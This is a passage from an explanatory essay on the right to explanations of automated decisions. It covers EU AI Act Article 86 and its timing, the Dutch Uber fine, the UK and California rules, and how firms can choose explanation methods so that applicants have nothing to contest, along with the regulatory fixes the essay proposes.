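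The ruling sent CK's case back to the court in Vienna more than five years after she had won a final judgment. Regulators have since begun to work out the details of the right to an explanation. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority consulted in April 2026 on a 31-page draft covering the difference between general and specific explanations and the limits of trade secrecy.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

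The GDPR's right depends on automation, so a company may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare, even if a person makes the final choice. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

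Article 86 awkwardly applies before the sections of the AI Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the duties on high-risk systems the regulation's most consequential change. Under the amended timetable in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but the sections on high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the timetable does not postpone.

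The right to an explanation already exists on paper, but an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The duties to keep logs and to give organisations using a system enough information to interpret its output are also delayed. For 16 months, people may be able to request explanations from employers whose suppliers do not yet have to help provide them.

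### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, fining Uber €824,990,000 after its software blocked drivers from working. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 the software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. It says Uber has now stopped the violations.

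French drivers had complained through a human rights group in 2020. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". In an earlier decision, the Dutch authority had fined Uber €10 million and found that the form drivers needed to request their data was too hard to reach in the app.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority has not published how many drivers the automated suspensions affected, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

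Uber was fined for how it made and disclosed its decisions. The published summary does not include the number of suspended drivers who had committed fraud, so it is unclear whether a human reviewer would have reversed many of the suspensions or hardly any.

Article 22, the rule Uber broke, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions, according to PPC Land. A company that met those conditions could decide by software alone, even if a human could make the decision instead.

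### Britain and California

Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they interpret that right, but it does not bind them.

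From 1 January 2027, rules under California's privacy law apply to businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Businesses must notify people beforehand, usually let them opt out, and on request explain the system's logic well enough for them to understand how it used their data to produce its output. The rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, and they exclude much lending data because federal financial privacy law covers it.

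A business in California may also leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas in Europe it must show them to an authority or court that can overrule it. For someone in CK's position, this difference matters more than the wording of the right, because the firm's account was wrong and a longer account from the same firm might not have corrected the error.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

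Researchers developed most explanation methods to understand their own models. A lender answering a refused applicant has a different incentive, because a revealing explanation could lead to a complaint. Bordt and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their purpose when the interests of the two sides are opposed.

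Bordt and colleagues start from the premise that no single explanation of a model's output is the true one. Whoever produces an explanation has to choose a method, its settings and a reference case, and often chooses the model as well. A company that wants to avoid a challenge can make these choices so that the applicant has nothing to contest. They think explanations are ambiguous enough that the company can do this without designing its model to deceive a particular explanation method.

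A lender can easily hide a factor's influence through its choice of reference applicant. If recent immigrants tend to have short credit histories and the lender does not want to discuss that, it can compare a borrower with a reference applicant whose history is equally short. SHAP will then give credit history a value of zero, and the borrower will have no grounds for complaint because the arithmetic is correct.

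The best reply is that the law can take these choices away from the company. A regulator could specify the reference case, for example by requiring lenders to use applicants who barely passed, and could also require notices to state the smallest change that would have won approval. Inspectors with access to the model could then recalculate a sample of notices and penalise companies for false ones. A counterfactual is especially easy to check because it specifies what the model would do, so a single run can refute it.

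One remaining objection is that no prescribed method would be uniquely correct either. This is true, but a convention can still limit a company's choices. Accounting rules for the falling value of machinery are also partly conventions, and they stop a company from picking whichever figure looks best that year.

An inspector who has the model usually doesn't need explanations to detect discrimination, as the audits of deployed systems showed. But inspectors cannot examine every refusal, and often only the borrower can spot an error in the file. A prescribed and inspected explanation could therefore help people correct mistakes and reapply, even if it is a poor way to make an unwilling company reveal bias. The American notice falls short of this standard because the lender chooses the comparison and the borrower cannot check the result.

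### Decisions that nobody challenged

CK took a dispute over €10 a month through two Austrian authorities, two Austrian courts and the CJEU. Few people would do the same, and some don't know they could. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority did not know about their right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them.

We therefore cannot tell from legal records how often systems go wrong. Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 1% of them complain, while another wrongly refuses 100 and 10% complain. Each receives ten justified complaints, although the first made ten times as many mistakes. The first lender's complaint rate might be lower because its explanations are more soothing. A company that has never faced a case may explain its decisions well, or may have persuaded people there was nothing to dispute.

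The cases that reach a regulator are also unrepresentative. European statistics for 2018 to 2023 show the Netherlands imposing fines in 0.03% of cases, and by May 2026 courts had annulled or were reviewing close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR, according to PPC Land. Counting fines would therefore give a poor estimate of how many companies broke the rules, and it would not show how many people received a wrong decision.

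To find that out, a regulator would have to draw a random sample of refusals, including undisputed ones, and check them against independent evidence. Amsterdam did something similar when experts reinvestigated the welfare applications its model had flagged. Lenders could do this only in part, because nobody can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid. They could at least check whether the data was correct and whether the reasons they gave matched what the model did.
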